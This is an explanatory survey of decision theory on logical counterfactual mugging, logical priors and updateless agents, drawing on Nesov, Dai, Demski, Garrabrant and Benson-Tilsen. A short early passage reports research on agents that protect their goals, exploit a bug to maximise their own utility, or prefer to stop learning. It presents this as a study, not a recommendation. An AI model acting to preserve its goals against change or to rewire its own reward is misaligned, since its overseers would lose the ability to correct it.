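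There is formal work on when agents preserve their aims. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved that this depends on how the agent evaluates its future. They compare three designs:

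| Design | Judges the future by | Foresees how a rewrite changes its later actions? | Attitude to rewriting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | not necessarily | seeks it |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | no | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present utility function | yes | makes only harmless changes |

The running example is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum. The hedonistic design exploits the bug because every future would then score the maximum. The ignorant design may damage itself by accident. The realistic design leaves the bug alone because it predicts that the altered program would play worse chess.

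The agent that writes P is realistic in this sense, because it foresees what P will do and judges the result by its present standard. If its logical prior is part of that standard, we should expect it to want to preserve the prior. Everitt and colleagues also warn that if a realistic agent's initial utility function changes as it learns, the agent will want to become one that does not learn. Benson-Tilsen's agent is in much the same position with its caring measure.

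The theorem does not cover the mugging, however, so it is best read as an analogy for the successor argument. In its model, agents can rewrite their policies or utility functions but their beliefs stay fixed, and an agent's rewrites cannot affect what it observes. Omega breaks that last assumption, because whether the $10,000 arrives depends on the bit the agent wrote. The theorem also allows a later policy to act badly in situations that never come up, on the assumption that this has no effect. It can have an effect with a logical coin, because if the digit is odd, Omega never asks P for money, but the payment still depends on how P would have answered.

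### Does the other case exist?

In 2009 Nesov leaned towards the view that an AI, at least, should pay. By the time of Dai's 2012 thread he was arguing against paying, on the grounds that a computed fact is a different kind of thing from a coin toss.

In the problem, the heads and tails cases both exist and both matter, so an agent that sees how the coin landed learns which case it is in. An agent that computes the digit instead learns which case exists. If the digit is even, there is no odd case, so the agent has nothing to gain there by paying.

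Nesov supported this by describing updateless agents as coordinating on a single strategy across different situations. They may base the strategy on anything they all know. The version of an agent that sees heads and the version that sees tails do not share the result of the toss, so they have to ignore it. But all the versions that can compute a digit of pi know it, so they can use it and should keep the $100.

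Dai answered by supposing that Omega explains the set-up before you can compute the digit, and lets you replace yourself with an agent that would give way later. The replacement is an improvement by your present probabilities, so what decision theory would have you refuse it? Nesov first said he would think long enough to compute the digit before deciding, but in Dai's case the computing power comes only later. Nesov then wrote that he was confused and no longer knew how to decide such problems.

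He was troubled that learning the digit seemed to make the agent worse off whatever the digit was. Information doesn't normally harm someone who is free to ignore it. In the mugging, the agent can adopt a policy worth $4,950 before computing anything. If it waits and computes the digit first, it gets nothing either way. It refuses to pay if the digit is even, and if the digit is odd, Omega has already predicted that it would have refused.

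Dai's reply adequately defends *building* a paying successor. While the maker is writing P, it can't appeal to the fact that one of the two cases doesn't exist, because it doesn't know which one. Nesov's point still applies to an agent that already has the proof and never had the chance to choose without it.

Paying can also be defended without appealing to impossible worlds. About half of all remote digits are even, so if P meets a hundred Omegas, each with a different digit, it will lose about $5,000 by paying fifty times and gain about $500,000 by collecting fifty times, all in the actual world. A P that refuses gets nothing. The argument's proposer offered a version of this in the 2012 thread but admitted it was cheating, because it turns one mugging into many. Nesov agreed that paying is right to the extent that the problem can't be isolated from others like it, but he thought the problem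 statement should then include that condition. For an agent that writes a single program to cover its whole future, the version with many Omegas is arguably the better description.

### What Omega has to work out

The bet on the digit is equivalent to the choice of bit only if Omega can tell, when the digit is odd, what P would have done if it were even. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objected that there may be no such fact. Suppose P always verifies the digit before paying. If the digit is odd, P will find it odd every time, so P could never act after verifying that it is even. If P doesn't check, Omega can falsely tell it that the digit is even and see what it does, but a P that checks would catch the lie.

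Nesov's 2009 post gives one answer, in which Omega edits the agent's program, so an agent gains nothing by computing the digit first in the hope of winning both ways. Suppose program P only computes the 10,001st digit of pi, which is 5, and hands over $100 if the digit is odd. Omega asks for the money only if the digit is even, so P never pays when asked. If Omega just ran P, it would see P pay and would reward it anyway. Instead, Omega finds the place where P works out the parity, overwrites the result with "even", and runs the edited program. The edited program keeps its $100, so Omega keeps the $10,000.

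A reply to the post adds that if Omega tests edited copies, a program that calculates that the digit is even can't tell whether the digit really is even or whether the program is a copy whose result was overwritten. It should therefore keep treating the parity as unknown, and pay. On this reading, the agent only has to distrust its own calculation, not imagine a logical truth turning out differently.

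Editing P is straightforward when everything it knows about the digit comes from one procedure. Another reply raised the question of what Omega should do if the coin is the parity of 10,000, or of zero. P relies on facts like these in everything it does, so there is no single line to change. Nesov conceded that editing gets harder as more of the program depends on the fact, but he expected the idea to carry over. The critic concluded that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit were, and that the result depends on the details of Omega's code. An agent that knew those details would rewrite itself until Omega's calculation came out in its favour. If such problems count, the critic argued, no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent.

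Some versions of the mugging avoid the difficulty. Omega could ask what P does when *told* that the digit is even. This is only an input, so Omega can find the answer by running P. Or a random process could choose which digit to use, and Omega could test P on a digit that really is even, such as the 10,000th. Both versions behave like the mugging with an ordinary coin.

For the version that remains, a commenter on the 2012 post suggested comparing proofs. A false statement implies everything, so if the digit is odd, "if it is even, P pays" and "if it is even, P refuses" are both theorems, but one may be easier to prove than the other. If P's code plainly says to pay on request, a short argument leads from "the digit is even" to "P pays". The proof of "P refuses" goes through a long computation showing that the digit is odd, which contradicts the assumption, so anything follows. Omega can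 go by the conclusion with the shorter proof.

The rule fails when the coin's outcome is easy to prove. If there were a very short proof that the digit is odd, both conditionals would have short proofs for that reason alone, and Omega's verdict might no longer depend on P's code. One commenter asked why the agent should suffer for that. Another suggested that a logical coin might be simply a fact much harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. If the coin were as simple as whether 1 equals 1, the maker would have known the answer and would never have wanted P to pay.

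That makes the conclusion somewhat less strange. A successor does not have to pay for the sake of a world where 2 + 2 = 5, as long as its maker could already add. But a powerful enough successor may find the millionth digit of pi just as obvious as 2 + 2, and it still has to pay when the bet is on that digit.

As with an ordinary coin, Omega's method doesn't have to be perfect, or even principled. At 50-50 odds, "pay" is the better bit as long as Omega, in the odd case, is more than one percentage point likelier to reward a paying program than a refusing one. The maker can believe that without a theory of impossible worlds, but it needs some reason to think that Omega's verdict depends on the bit. If it doesn't, paying loses $50 on average and the argument fails.

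### Where the weights come from

An agent with a complete account of what would happen in the odd case must still decide how much weight to give that case. *the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* illustrates this with 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), a number nearly twenty thousand digits long whose first digit is 2. Omega asks the agent for $10 if the first digit is even. If the digit is odd, Omega pays $9 to an agent it predicts would have paid in the even case.

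At even odds you should refuse, since 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 10 is a loss of 50 cents. But first digits are not evenly spread. By Benford's law, which describes the leading digits of many kinds of large numbers, the chance of an even one is only 39.11%. Paying is then worth

0.6089 × 9 − 0.3911 × 10 ≈ $1.57.

The right weights for the even and odd cases can't be determined from within either case, because the digit's parity is certain in each. An agent that knows the digit has to ask what probability it would have assigned if it hadn't known, and there may be several defensible answers. A reader of the post added that if Omega might equally have picked a digit of pi, the weights should move closer to equal.

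The problem is easier for an agent writing a successor, because the agent is already in a state of ignorance and doesn't have to reconstruct one. It can use the probabilities it has, but the successor inherits any bad ones too.

### Should an agent always do what it would have precommitted to?

All of this concerns what a maker wants from P. Suppose instead that an agent with no maker meets Omega with the digit already computed. The conclusion that this agent should also pay depends on the first premise of the original list, and commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asked how sure anyone was of that premise.

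One person wanted a proof that agents always do at least as well as others if they act as they would have precommitted to act. Another replied that no such proof is possible, since a universe could punish agents for exactly that, and no strategy is best in every possible universe. A commenter thought it was obviously true that such agents do best unless something singles them out for punishment, but said this weaker claim was hard to formalise, partly because in some problems the agent knows more than the predictor. "Find the winning strategy and follow it" is also good advice that an agent with limited computing power can't always follow, because it can't always find that strategy.

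The discussion under the post separates the question of what kind of AI to write from the question of which decision theory to follow. Someone writing an AI will very likely want it to have a logical prior. The second question is harder, and the successor argument doesn't settle it without the disputed premise.

The argument is sound for an agent that assigns probabilities to logical facts and is willing to bet on them. The agent must also be able to fix its successor's behavior, have to do so before it can compute the coin, and expect Omega's verdict to depend on the successor it writes. By its current probabilities, such an agent does better with a successor that pays. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an agent that can't compute the coin as "stupid" and holds that it should agree to pay. An agent that has already computed an even digit gives the odd case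 no weight, so it prefers, by $100, a successor that refuses. Benson-Tilsen points out that the starting prior can contain logical facts without causing trouble, because versions of the agent conflict only over facts learned later, which earlier versions were unsure of.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

Some people accept the updateless answer for coins but reject it for digits. Their agent keeps a fixed prior over the ways the world might be, whatever it observes, but lets its own calculations change its probabilities. It pays in the ordinary mugging but refuses in the logical one as soon as it has computed that the digit is even.

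An agent that updates on its own thinking never has to make sacrifices for the sake of possibilities that depend on arithmetic it can refute. It also has one less reason to make rash commitments, because it can always reconsider them. An agent that will stand by its earliest probabilities may see an advantage in locking in a demand before it has thought about how others will respond.

This agent gives up $4,950, by its own estimate before it computes the digit. It also gives up some freedom to think. Suppose it meets Omega and hears that the digit is even, but has not yet checked. It does not update on what it hears, so it still values a policy of paying at $4,950. It can foresee that it will refuse to pay if it calculates the digit, and that an accurate Omega will have taken this into account. It therefore expects to do better by not calculating the digit.

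Computing is also hard to distinguish from observing. If P works out the parity in its own memory, that is a computation, but reading the same answer off a pocket calculator looks like an observation. A commenter on the 2012 post imagined an ordinary fact locked in a safe whose combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. Someone who can't open the safe is ignorant of that fact only because they haven't done the calculation. The middle position needs a rule for such cases, and under any such rule, small changes in how the agent gets its information will change whether it pays.

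Defenders can reply that logical muggings are rare, and that an agent that sees one coming can always precommit, for instance by building another agent that will pay. But an agent that does this has accepted the successor argument. It is not reflectively stable, and the agent it builds acts on logical probabilities that its maker has abandoned or soon will abandon. Nesov pointed out in the 2012 thread that an agent relying on precommitment may not get the chance early enough and has to plan for every detail in advance.

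The claim that such problems are rare is also questionable. Agents are unlikely to meet Omega, but Dai's original puzzle was about a bargain between a paperclip maker and a staple maker, and bargains are common. If agents often make deals before working out who will benefit, those that take the middle position could lose much more than the single prize in a thought experiment.

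## Can a prior stay ignorant of new results and still be useful?

An agent that keeps its logical prior still has to work out which policy the prior rates best. That takes a long computation, which may produce the digit the agent needs to ignore. Benson-Tilsen asks how you can "meta-think without doing any actual thinking". The agent also has to keep computing after it has chosen a policy, because most of its decisions will go better if it does.

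A good design has to handle two kinds of bet on the same digit of pi. In a *straight bet*, such as the previous section's even-money bet of $100, the agent should calculate the digit before it picks a side. In a *counterfactual bet*, which is counterfactual mugging with the digit as the coin, it should pay Omega when the digit is even, as if it had never done the calculation. Here "should" means by the standard of the prior, as discussed in the previous section. An agent that never calculates digits does badly on the straight bet, and one that lets every calculation change its probabilities does badly on the counterfactual bet.

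*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) already provides a theory for straight bets. It develops an account of rational choice that does not assume logical omniscience, and its examples include bets on remote digits of pi. The hard part is getting both bets right with one procedure.

### Random proofs from theories that may be inconsistent

Vladimir Slepnev brought this problem to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in September 2013. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, he and Paul Christiano wanted a probability distribution over theories whose contradictions the agent's makers had not yet discovered. For example, one theory might add to arithmetic the axiom "the billionth digit of pi is even", and another the axiom that it is odd. One of these theories is inconsistent, but you have to compute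 the digit to find out which.

The group started from Fallenstein and Christiano's construction, which goes through possible axioms one at a time. If the theory so far doesn't settle an axiom, the construction adds either the axiom or its negation at random. The group relaxed the consistency test so that a theory passed if it had no *short* proof of a contradiction. But the construction can then get stuck, because a theory T may pass the test while T plus A and T plus "not A" both fail it. Going back to adjust the earlier probabilities might have helped, but the group dropped the idea because nobody could see how to stop them oscillating.

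They next tried giving every complete theory a quality between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency constraint. A consistent theory gets 1, and a theory that breaks constraints with a total probability of 0.01 gets 0.99. The quality of a statement is the quality of the best theory that contains it. This worked until they applied it to the conditionals Omega needs, such as "if the digit were even, the agent would pay". They defined "A counterfactually implies B" to mean that "A and B" has the same quality as A. But the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor disprove that arithmetic is consistent, and adding either answer gives a theory of quality 1. By this definition, the axioms counterfactually imply both that arithmetic is consistent and that it isn't.

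The third attempt began with a distinction between natural and *spurious* proofs. Suppose an agent will not in fact take a certain action. A natural proof of what the action would have earned works from the rules of the situation. A spurious proof simulates the agent, establishes that it does not take the action, and derives whatever you like from the false assumption that it does. Spurious proofs tend to be long because they contain a full simulation of the agent. The group therefore imagined drawing proofs at random, with a probability that depends on length, and throwing out the invalid ones. If we treat each proof of "X implies Y" as an arrow from X to Y, then

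P(utility is u | action is a)

is the probability that a random arrow ends at "utility is u", given that it starts at "action is a" and ends at some statement about utility.

This works even if the theory is inconsistent. If the billionth digit is odd, the theory that assumes it is even can prove every statement, but only by way of the long calculation of the digit. If every extra symbol halved the chance of drawing a proof, a proof that was a million symbols longer would get 2^(−1,000,000) times the weight. Most of the weight goes to short proofs that use the axiom that the digit is even. Sampling more proofs makes the agent's estimates more precise but doesn't increase the weight of the long proofs, so the agent doesn't gradually learn the digit.

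The remaining flaw was that an agent that gives the even and odd theories equal weight, and only compares actions, will accept a straight bet on the digit without calculating it. Slepnev fixed this using Wei Dai's idea of choosing the next program to run instead of the next action. He called the result *UDT1.5*, a version of updateless decision theory. The agent uses the probabilities from random proofs to look for a program B for which "the agent runs B" leads to the highest expected utility. It then runs B and returns B's output.

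With equal weight on the two theories, some of the available programs compare like this:

| Bet | Program | "Even" theory | "Odd" theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | bet on even | +$100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Straight | calculate the digit and bet on the result | +$100 | +$100 | +$100 |
| Counterfactual | pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Counterfactual | calculate the digit and refuse if it is even | $0 | $0 | $0 |

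A short proof, which doesn't require the digit, shows the agent that a program that calculates the parity and bets on it wins the straight bet in both theories. So the agent runs that program. Learning the digit then does no harm, because the agent has already chosen its program. In the counterfactual bet, it runs the program that pays. The last row of the table assumes that Omega rewards only programs it judges would have paid on an even digit. UDT1.5 takes Omega's method from the description of the world, so it does not solve the earlier problem of how Omega could make that judgment.

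Slepnev claimed success only "given a suitable prior", which requires somebody to choose the theories and weight them. The agent stays ignorant only of facts on which the chosen theories differ. Also, if the consequences of a program take longer to prove than the digit takes to compute, most of the arrows in the inconsistent theory would come from proofs that derive anything from a contradiction, and the agent's estimates would be worthless.

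### Proofs as observations

An updateless agent can respond to rain without changing its prior because its policy has one entry for rain and another for sunshine. Demski (2015), in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, proposed treating the agent's own logical checks the same way. The agent freezes its approximation of the prior, and its policy specifies what to do for each sequence of results the checks might give.

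He illustrates the need for this with Sandy, who could bet with Omega at favourable odds on digits of pi too remote for even Omega to predict. Omega cannot enforce payment, so it bets only with people it predicts will pay when they lose. Sandy is updateless about ordinary coins, but she keeps refining her approximation of the logical prior. Once she has lost, she can prove that winning was impossible, so paying looks like a pure loss. Omega foresees this and never offers her a bet. If Sandy froze the approximation, she would pay when she lost, and Omega would bet with her.

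Her frozen prior needs a probability for every result a check could give, including results that will never occur. Demski suggested pretending that the checks are random. Any set of sentences might have a 25% chance of failing at the first step, half that at the next, and so on, for a total of 50%. This is easy to compute but very crude. It doesn't even make a set of sentences more likely to fail when you add another.

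Demski's later post *Naturalistic Logical Updates* replaces the pretend randomness with a prior that knows something about proof. It again builds theories from random sentences and rejects any sentence that clashes with those already accepted. But the test for clashes now uses a logic of provability, a set of rules about what arithmetic can prove that a program can check. One rule is that whatever arithmetic proves is true. A sampled theory therefore can't contain both "arithmetic proves X" and "not X", which gives

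P(X | arithmetic proves X) = 1.

The agent conditions on the existence of a proof, so it doesn't matter whether its own theorem prover or another machine found the proof. In Christiano's earlier work, the two cases led to different probabilities, which he called a paradox of ignorance. Slepnev asked why the agent shouldn't simply condition on X. The reply was that an updateless agent does not automatically trust what its later self proves. If its designers hard-wired an update on X, the agent would want to remove it from its program.

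This design should handle both bets, at least in outline. Suppose the agent proves that the digit is even, and nothing in the odd case depends on what it does next. Its best policy is then close to that of an ordinary updating agent, so it bets on even. Omega's offer does link the two cases, so there the best policy is to pay. But Demski only sketched the decision procedure, and he did not show that the agent's probabilities become coherent as it finds more proofs. The prior also ignores failed proof searches, so the agent would not become more doubtful after years without finding a proof, as a mathematician would.

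### The thin prior problem

In 2017, Benson-Tilsen stated the general problem these designs were meant to solve. In his terms, a prior *incorporates* a logical fact if the prior starts to penalise worlds where that fact is false as the agent computes it more precisely. A thin prior never does this. He would also accept a prior that is "updateless enough", perhaps judged by whether the agent using it is reflectively stable.

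A prior that gave every statement even odds forever would pass this test, so he adds other requirements. The prior must contain enough information about the consequences of policies for the agent to choose between them. It must also let the agent benefit from the results of computations, however much computing power it has. Finally, he wants the prior to be "thin, not small". A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and then uses to decide how to do all its later thinking. He objects that small priors give very little information about what the agent will do.

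The simplest mathematical form for a thin prior is a single probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. Each position stands for a sentence, and the digit there shows whether that sentence is true. Designers could require every string to follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not". They could also require that the agent can quickly compute the probability of any finite list of results.

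A more general form is a function that takes a list o of computational results and returns a distribution P[o]. This is the agent's best guess about a world in which the computations came out that way. If the function always satisfies

P[o and ψ](φ) = P[o](φ and ψ) / P[o](ψ),

it amounts to a single distribution with ordinary conditional probabilities. If it doesn't have to, then supposing that a computation gave some result can differ from learning that it did. Causal decision theory draws a similar line between acting and learning how one acts. Benson-Tilsen also allows a version that has a separate distribution for each action the agent might take.

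With any of these, an agent that had already calculated that the digit is even could still ask what follows if it is odd. The agent couldn't do this with a logical inductor, although logical inductors learn much better than the priors from random theories.

Garrabrant had hoped to get around this with a variant, the universal inductor, which he defines in *Universal Inductors*. It starts with no axioms and has a proper probability distribution over infinite strings every day. You can condition it on the axioms of arithmetic to get beliefs about arithmetic, or condition the same inductor on the axioms of set theory instead. This looked like a prior that an agent could return to.

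Benson-Tilsen uses the 10^100th binary digit of pi to show why a universal inductor doesn't stay ignorant of new results. Suppose we condition the inductor on enough of arithmetic to define the digit, then look at the probability it assigns to the digit being 0. On day 10, the probability is about 50% at best, because there has been no time to calculate the digit. On day 10^100, with exactly the same axioms, the probability is close to 0% or 100%, and correct, because the inductor's traders have calculated the digit and their trades have moved the price. If the digit turned out to be 0, there is no sensible way to get the probabilities the inductor would have assigned had the calculation given 1.

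Garrabrant tried to design an agent that would choose its policy without looking at the logical facts it proves. One part of the agent would prove the facts. Another would use the universal inductor to choose a policy, with an action for every list of facts the first part might produce.

However, the inductor does not need the list. A short program can print the digits of pi, but a string that follows pi for a billion places and then departs from it takes a longer program. A powerful inductor given a string that begins like pi will therefore predict the true digits, even without being given any information that connects the string to arithmetic. Garrabrant had modelled uncertainty about which theory is true, but the mugging requires uncertainty about what a computation will output.

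### Two obstacles for agents that use inductors

Garrabrant described two more general difficulties in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). One is that an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. For example, an agent might choose between $5 and $10 by using an inductor to predict the result of each choice. A rich trader bets that if the agent takes the $10, it will turn out badly. The agent believes the resulting price and takes the $5. Because the bet's condition isn't met, the trader gets its money back and can make the same bet next time, so the agent can go on taking the $5 forever.

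The usual remedy is to make the agent try each action at random now and then. This could be disastrous if some actions are dangerous. It also misleads the agent, because a random action is harder to predict than a deliberate one. Suppose a predictor who knows exactly as much as the agent gives it a large reward for being *expected* to take the $5. When the agent experiments, the prediction is already fixed, so taking the $10 always earns more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 nearly every time and misses the large reward. An inductor that gives probability 1 to everything proved so far can handle the simple choice between $5 and $10, but not decisions whose consequences the agent can't prove.

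A thin prior would have this problem too, since it has to include information about the consequences of policies. An agent that has never paid Omega has no direct evidence about what happens to agents that pay.

The second obstacle is closer to counterfactual mugging. The agent again chooses between $5 and $10, but now it knows a bit b that a much more powerful predictor does not know. When b is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects it would have taken the $5 had b been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1. But an agent that decides after learning b takes the $10 in both cases, because when b is 0 there is no reward to win, and when b is 1 it no longer controls what it would have done had b been 0.

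Garrabrant thinks this situation is common. People with nothing to hide sometimes refuse to answer a question, even though it hurts them socially, so that refusing won't reveal anything when they do have a secret. He says poker is all about this.

If the agent foresees the problem before it learns b, it will want to commit to taking the $5, so it isn't reflectively stable. A Bayesian agent could solve this by going back to its prior over b and using it to choose a policy. An inductor has no such prior to go back to, because its prices don't separate what it was told from what its traders worked out.

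### Getting a prior back

Demski made two proposals in 2017 that avoid looking for a thin prior. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* judges a strategy by its average payoff over a sequence of similar problems, such as muggings on consecutive digits of pi. About half the digits are odd, so paying wins on average over the actual digits, and the agent never has to consider a mathematically impossible world. But if the sequence contains only the muggings in which the digit is even, paying loses every time, even though the agent's present situation is the same. The choice of sequence therefore plays the same role as a prior and is just as hard to justify.

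Demski's other proposal, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), uses the same inductor on two different days. The agent uses prices from an early day to choose a policy, which can itself use prices from a much later day. The agent pays Omega if the early traders couldn't compute the digit, and it can use the later prices on a straight bet. Demski calls this a "dirty trick" because it works only if someone picks the early day well, and the method provides no way to do that.

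Later work has looked for conditions that would make an inductor's early beliefs usable. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) admit that those beliefs make a terrible prior, since they can be almost anything. They want an agent to make up for this by acting on what it learns later whenever that does no harm, and they use a biased coin to show when acting on later learning is harmless.

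Omega picks a coin's bias at random, with every value equally likely, and lets you watch some practice tosses. It then tosses the coin for real. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega may give you $100. Suppose Omega decides whether to give you the $100 by considering what you would have done after heads, *given the practice tosses you saw*. You should use those tosses to estimate the bias, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice tosses, the chance of heads is 11/12, so you should refuse.

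Suppose instead that Omega pays out with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses you might have seen. You should then always pay, even after ten heads, because being willing to pay after one run of tosses raises your chance of the reward in every tails case, including those where you saw a different run. In general, an updateless agent should act as if it had updated on a piece of information unless its choice has a noticeable effect on cases where that information is different. Both bets on a digit of pi fit this principle.

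To apply it to calculations, the agent needs to know what counts as an observation. An inductor's prices change as it thinks, but it doesn't receive a separate list of results. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the whole list of prices as the observation, so a policy gives an action for each possible list. However, the inductor has no useful probability for a sentence that states every price, because that sentence is far longer than any the market is currently pricing.

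Sam Eisenstat's unpublished *Bayesian logical induction*, which Demski and colleagues describe, fills in these missing probabilities. Given the supposition that tomorrow's price list will be Q, today's probability for a sentence φ must be the price Q gives it. The probabilities of the possible lists must also balance:

today's price of φ = Σ P(tomorrow's list is Q) × (price of φ in Q).

If "the digit is even" costs 50 cents today, for example, the inductor could assign equal probability to a price of 90 cents and a price of 10 cents tomorrow. The price change is then an ordinary Bayesian update. The agent can choose a policy today that covers both outcomes, which Garrabrant's agent with the hidden bit couldn't do.

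But an inductor could meet the balance condition in a bad way, by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Any change would then be an event to which it had given probability zero. Demski and colleagues conclude that the conditions are incomplete and suggest more, including Martín Soto's rule that an inductor confident in a general claim should be confident in its instances, even very long ones. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would be enough. Soto and Demski had already defined an updateless agent of this sort in 2023, but Demski and colleagues say it is not a very good one.

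Even with a good prior, finding the best policy may be infeasible. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts by a pseudonymous researcher, begins by counting the possible policies. An agent that makes ten decisions, each with two possible actions, and sees one of two observations between decisions can face 1,023 different situations, so it has 2^1023 policies, or about 10^308. There is no general shortcut, because an environment could reward exactly one of these policies and punish all the others.

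*UDT1.01* concludes that updateless agents were never very ignorant. To evaluate every policy, an agent needs a prior that already contains a vast amount of data about how the world responds to each one, and nobody explains where that data came from. Diffractor proposes considering only environments where an agent can learn which commitments are beneficial, and thinks the objection that this is just updating is persuasive only because people are vague about what the prior contains. Diffractor reports some new insights and the outline of an algorithm, but not complete success.

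### What would count as a solution?

A solution would need a computable prior and a proof that computing it for longer does not shift weight between a digit being even and being odd. The same procedure should get both the straight bet and the counterfactual bet right, without a designer listing the digits that might serve as coins. It should also give sensible values to policies the agent has never tried.

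Finally, someone would have to prove that an agent with limited computing power would not want to replace this prior. Demski and colleagues prove that certain updateless agents do not want to modify themselves, but only under strong assumptions. One of their theorems in effect requires the agent to know how good its best future action will be before knowing which action that is. They offer only conjectures for agents with realistic limits. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and unreviewed follow-up, claims to remove the need for omniscience, but its guarantees concern long-run averages.

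The question was still open in 2026. Demski otherwise defends updateless decision theory in *Coherent Care*, but he calls its need for a prior a real disadvantage, since rival theories need only the agent's current beliefs. He says that which mathematical truths the prior should include is among the main philosophical questions for people who accept the theory.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that mathematics alone can answer this question. Probabilities and values are partly subjective, and he suspects the same is true of judgements about what would follow if a computation had come out differently. A good thin prior might then depend partly on human judgement, and asking for one might be the wrong way to divide up the problem. Christiano agreed about the human judgement but thought a solution ought to exist if the aim is a prior that is not actively bad, rather than a correct one. That aim seems more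 promising, because it would still rule out a prior that gives every statement even odds or one that a single rich trader can control, without requiring a proof that one way of weighting impossible worlds is uniquely right.

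## How long should an agent think before it fixes its prior?

An agent without a thin prior can still stop thinking at some point and use the probabilities it has by then as its prior. Any agent that rewrites its own program does something like this, intentionally or not, and the hard part is choosing when to stop.

### Son of X

When an agent of type X rewrites itself, decision theorists call the result "Son of X". For example, the agent that rewrites itself to cooperate before someone copies it becomes Son of causal decision theory. Scott Garrabrant found the label unsatisfying because, to learn anything about Son of X, you have to work out what X would build and then what that new agent would do, and you probably understand the new agent much less well than X. He still argued in 2016 that Son of X and logical updatelessness amount to the same thing.

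An updateless agent is itself a computation, so it can't ignore all computations when it chooses a policy. Garrabrant proposes giving the part that chooses the policy a small, fixed amount of computing power. Any fact that takes more computing than that to work out counts as an observation, which the agent will learn later. The policy specifies what to do for each way the fact could turn out.

You could write this policy as a table with a row for every possible set of results, or equivalently as a program that does the computations and returns the matching action. So a weak agent that chooses the policy is choosing which program to run once it has more computing power. An agent that expects faster hardware and can rewrite itself is already doing this, as the maker of P did before it met Omega. Its early beliefs serve as its logical prior, even if nobody designed them for that purpose.

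This doesn't settle how the weak agent should compare programs, and Garrabrant left the agent's decision theory open. Rewriting also comes too late for any digit the agent has already computed.

Christiano, who thinks we can deal with the problems caused by a poor logical prior later, asked why it matters that Son of X is opaque. If we trust X's decisions, he argued, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway.

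Benson-Tilsen connects this with the small prior, the finite set of beliefs that directs all of an agent's later thinking, and attributes the idea to Christiano. An agent with a small prior is probably reflectively stable, but in a rather trivial sense, since it does whatever looked best at one moment. Benson-Tilsen would accept a small prior if it contained enough knowledge for the agent to learn from later computations and people understood it well enough to rely on it, but producing such a prior takes some thinking.

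### The starting budget

Wei Dai had proposed something similar in January 2011, on a private mailing list. He called it UDT2, and when he reposted the message in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, he wrote that he was not very happy with it. Replying to Garrabrant, he described a dilemma about how much computation to allow the initial decision process. With too little, its logical probabilities may be so noisy that it makes a terrible decision. With too much, it learns logical facts that make it lose deals with agents who would have rewarded it for choosing without knowing them.

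Both mistakes can lead to the same action. In the usual mugging, with a $10,000 prize and a $100 payment, paying is the better policy if the probability that the digit is odd is above 1/101, or about 0.0099. Suppose the digit is even, but anyone who hasn't computed it should assign a probability of 0.5 to its being odd.

| When the agent fixes its policy | Probability of odd | Value of paying | Decision |
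|---|---|---|---|
| Too early | 0.005 | −$49.50 | refuse |
| In between | 0.5 | +$4,950 | pay |
| After computing the digit | 0 | −$100 | refuse |

Someone who sees only that the agent refused can't tell whether it needed more time or less. Noise can also make an agent accept bad deals. If a fact should have a probability of 0.001 but the early estimate is 0.5, the agent will agree to pay, even though that policy loses $89.90 on average by the better estimate.

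How much noise the agent can tolerate depends on the stakes. If the reward were only $110, the break-even probability would be about 0.476, and an agent that estimated 0.45 would turn down a deal worth $5. *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues that because it is unclear what the "real prior" is under logical uncertainty, updateless choices that are good however the odds shift are much better justified than gambles that depend on the odds. An agent could sensibly commit to the choices that don't depend on the odds first.

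There is also no reason to expect one stopping time to suit every fact. By the time an agent has learned that each digit appears about equally often in pi, it will probably have computed many of pi's digits, so it will refuse muggings on those. Its estimates for harder questions may still be nonsense at that point.

Running longer can also make it harder to say what the agent would have done if the digit were different. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes two logical inductors, one with most of its money held by traders that compute the digit in an obscure way. If Omega edits the digit, it may miss those traders and change only the other inductor's prices. Omega would then reward or punish the agents for how they think rather than what they do.

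Garrabrant did not claim to have solved Dai's dilemma. He planned to make the stopping time, the stage at which to read a logical inductor, an adjustable parameter, and to prove that the agent does well on sufficiently distant problems if the parameter is high enough. The proof would show what a solution would achieve, but not how to choose the parameter.

### Choosing a policy with an early inductor

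Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* turns this into a procedure that uses one inductor's prices from two different days. To act on day n, the agent uses the prices from an earlier day, f(n), where f grows more slowly than n, to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list. It then runs the policy with the highest estimate. That policy can use the prices from day n.

For this to work, the early estimates have to be reasonably accurate. Now and then the agent tries a policy according to a rule that looks random to the early market, so it can't stay stuck on taking $5 instead of $10. The list of policies must also grow slowly. If many new policies joined it at once, some would get high estimates by mistake, and an agent that picks the highest estimate would tend to pick those policies. With a slowly growing list, a trader can notice that the top-rated policies keep doing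 worse than estimated and make money by betting against everything near the top, which brings the estimates down.

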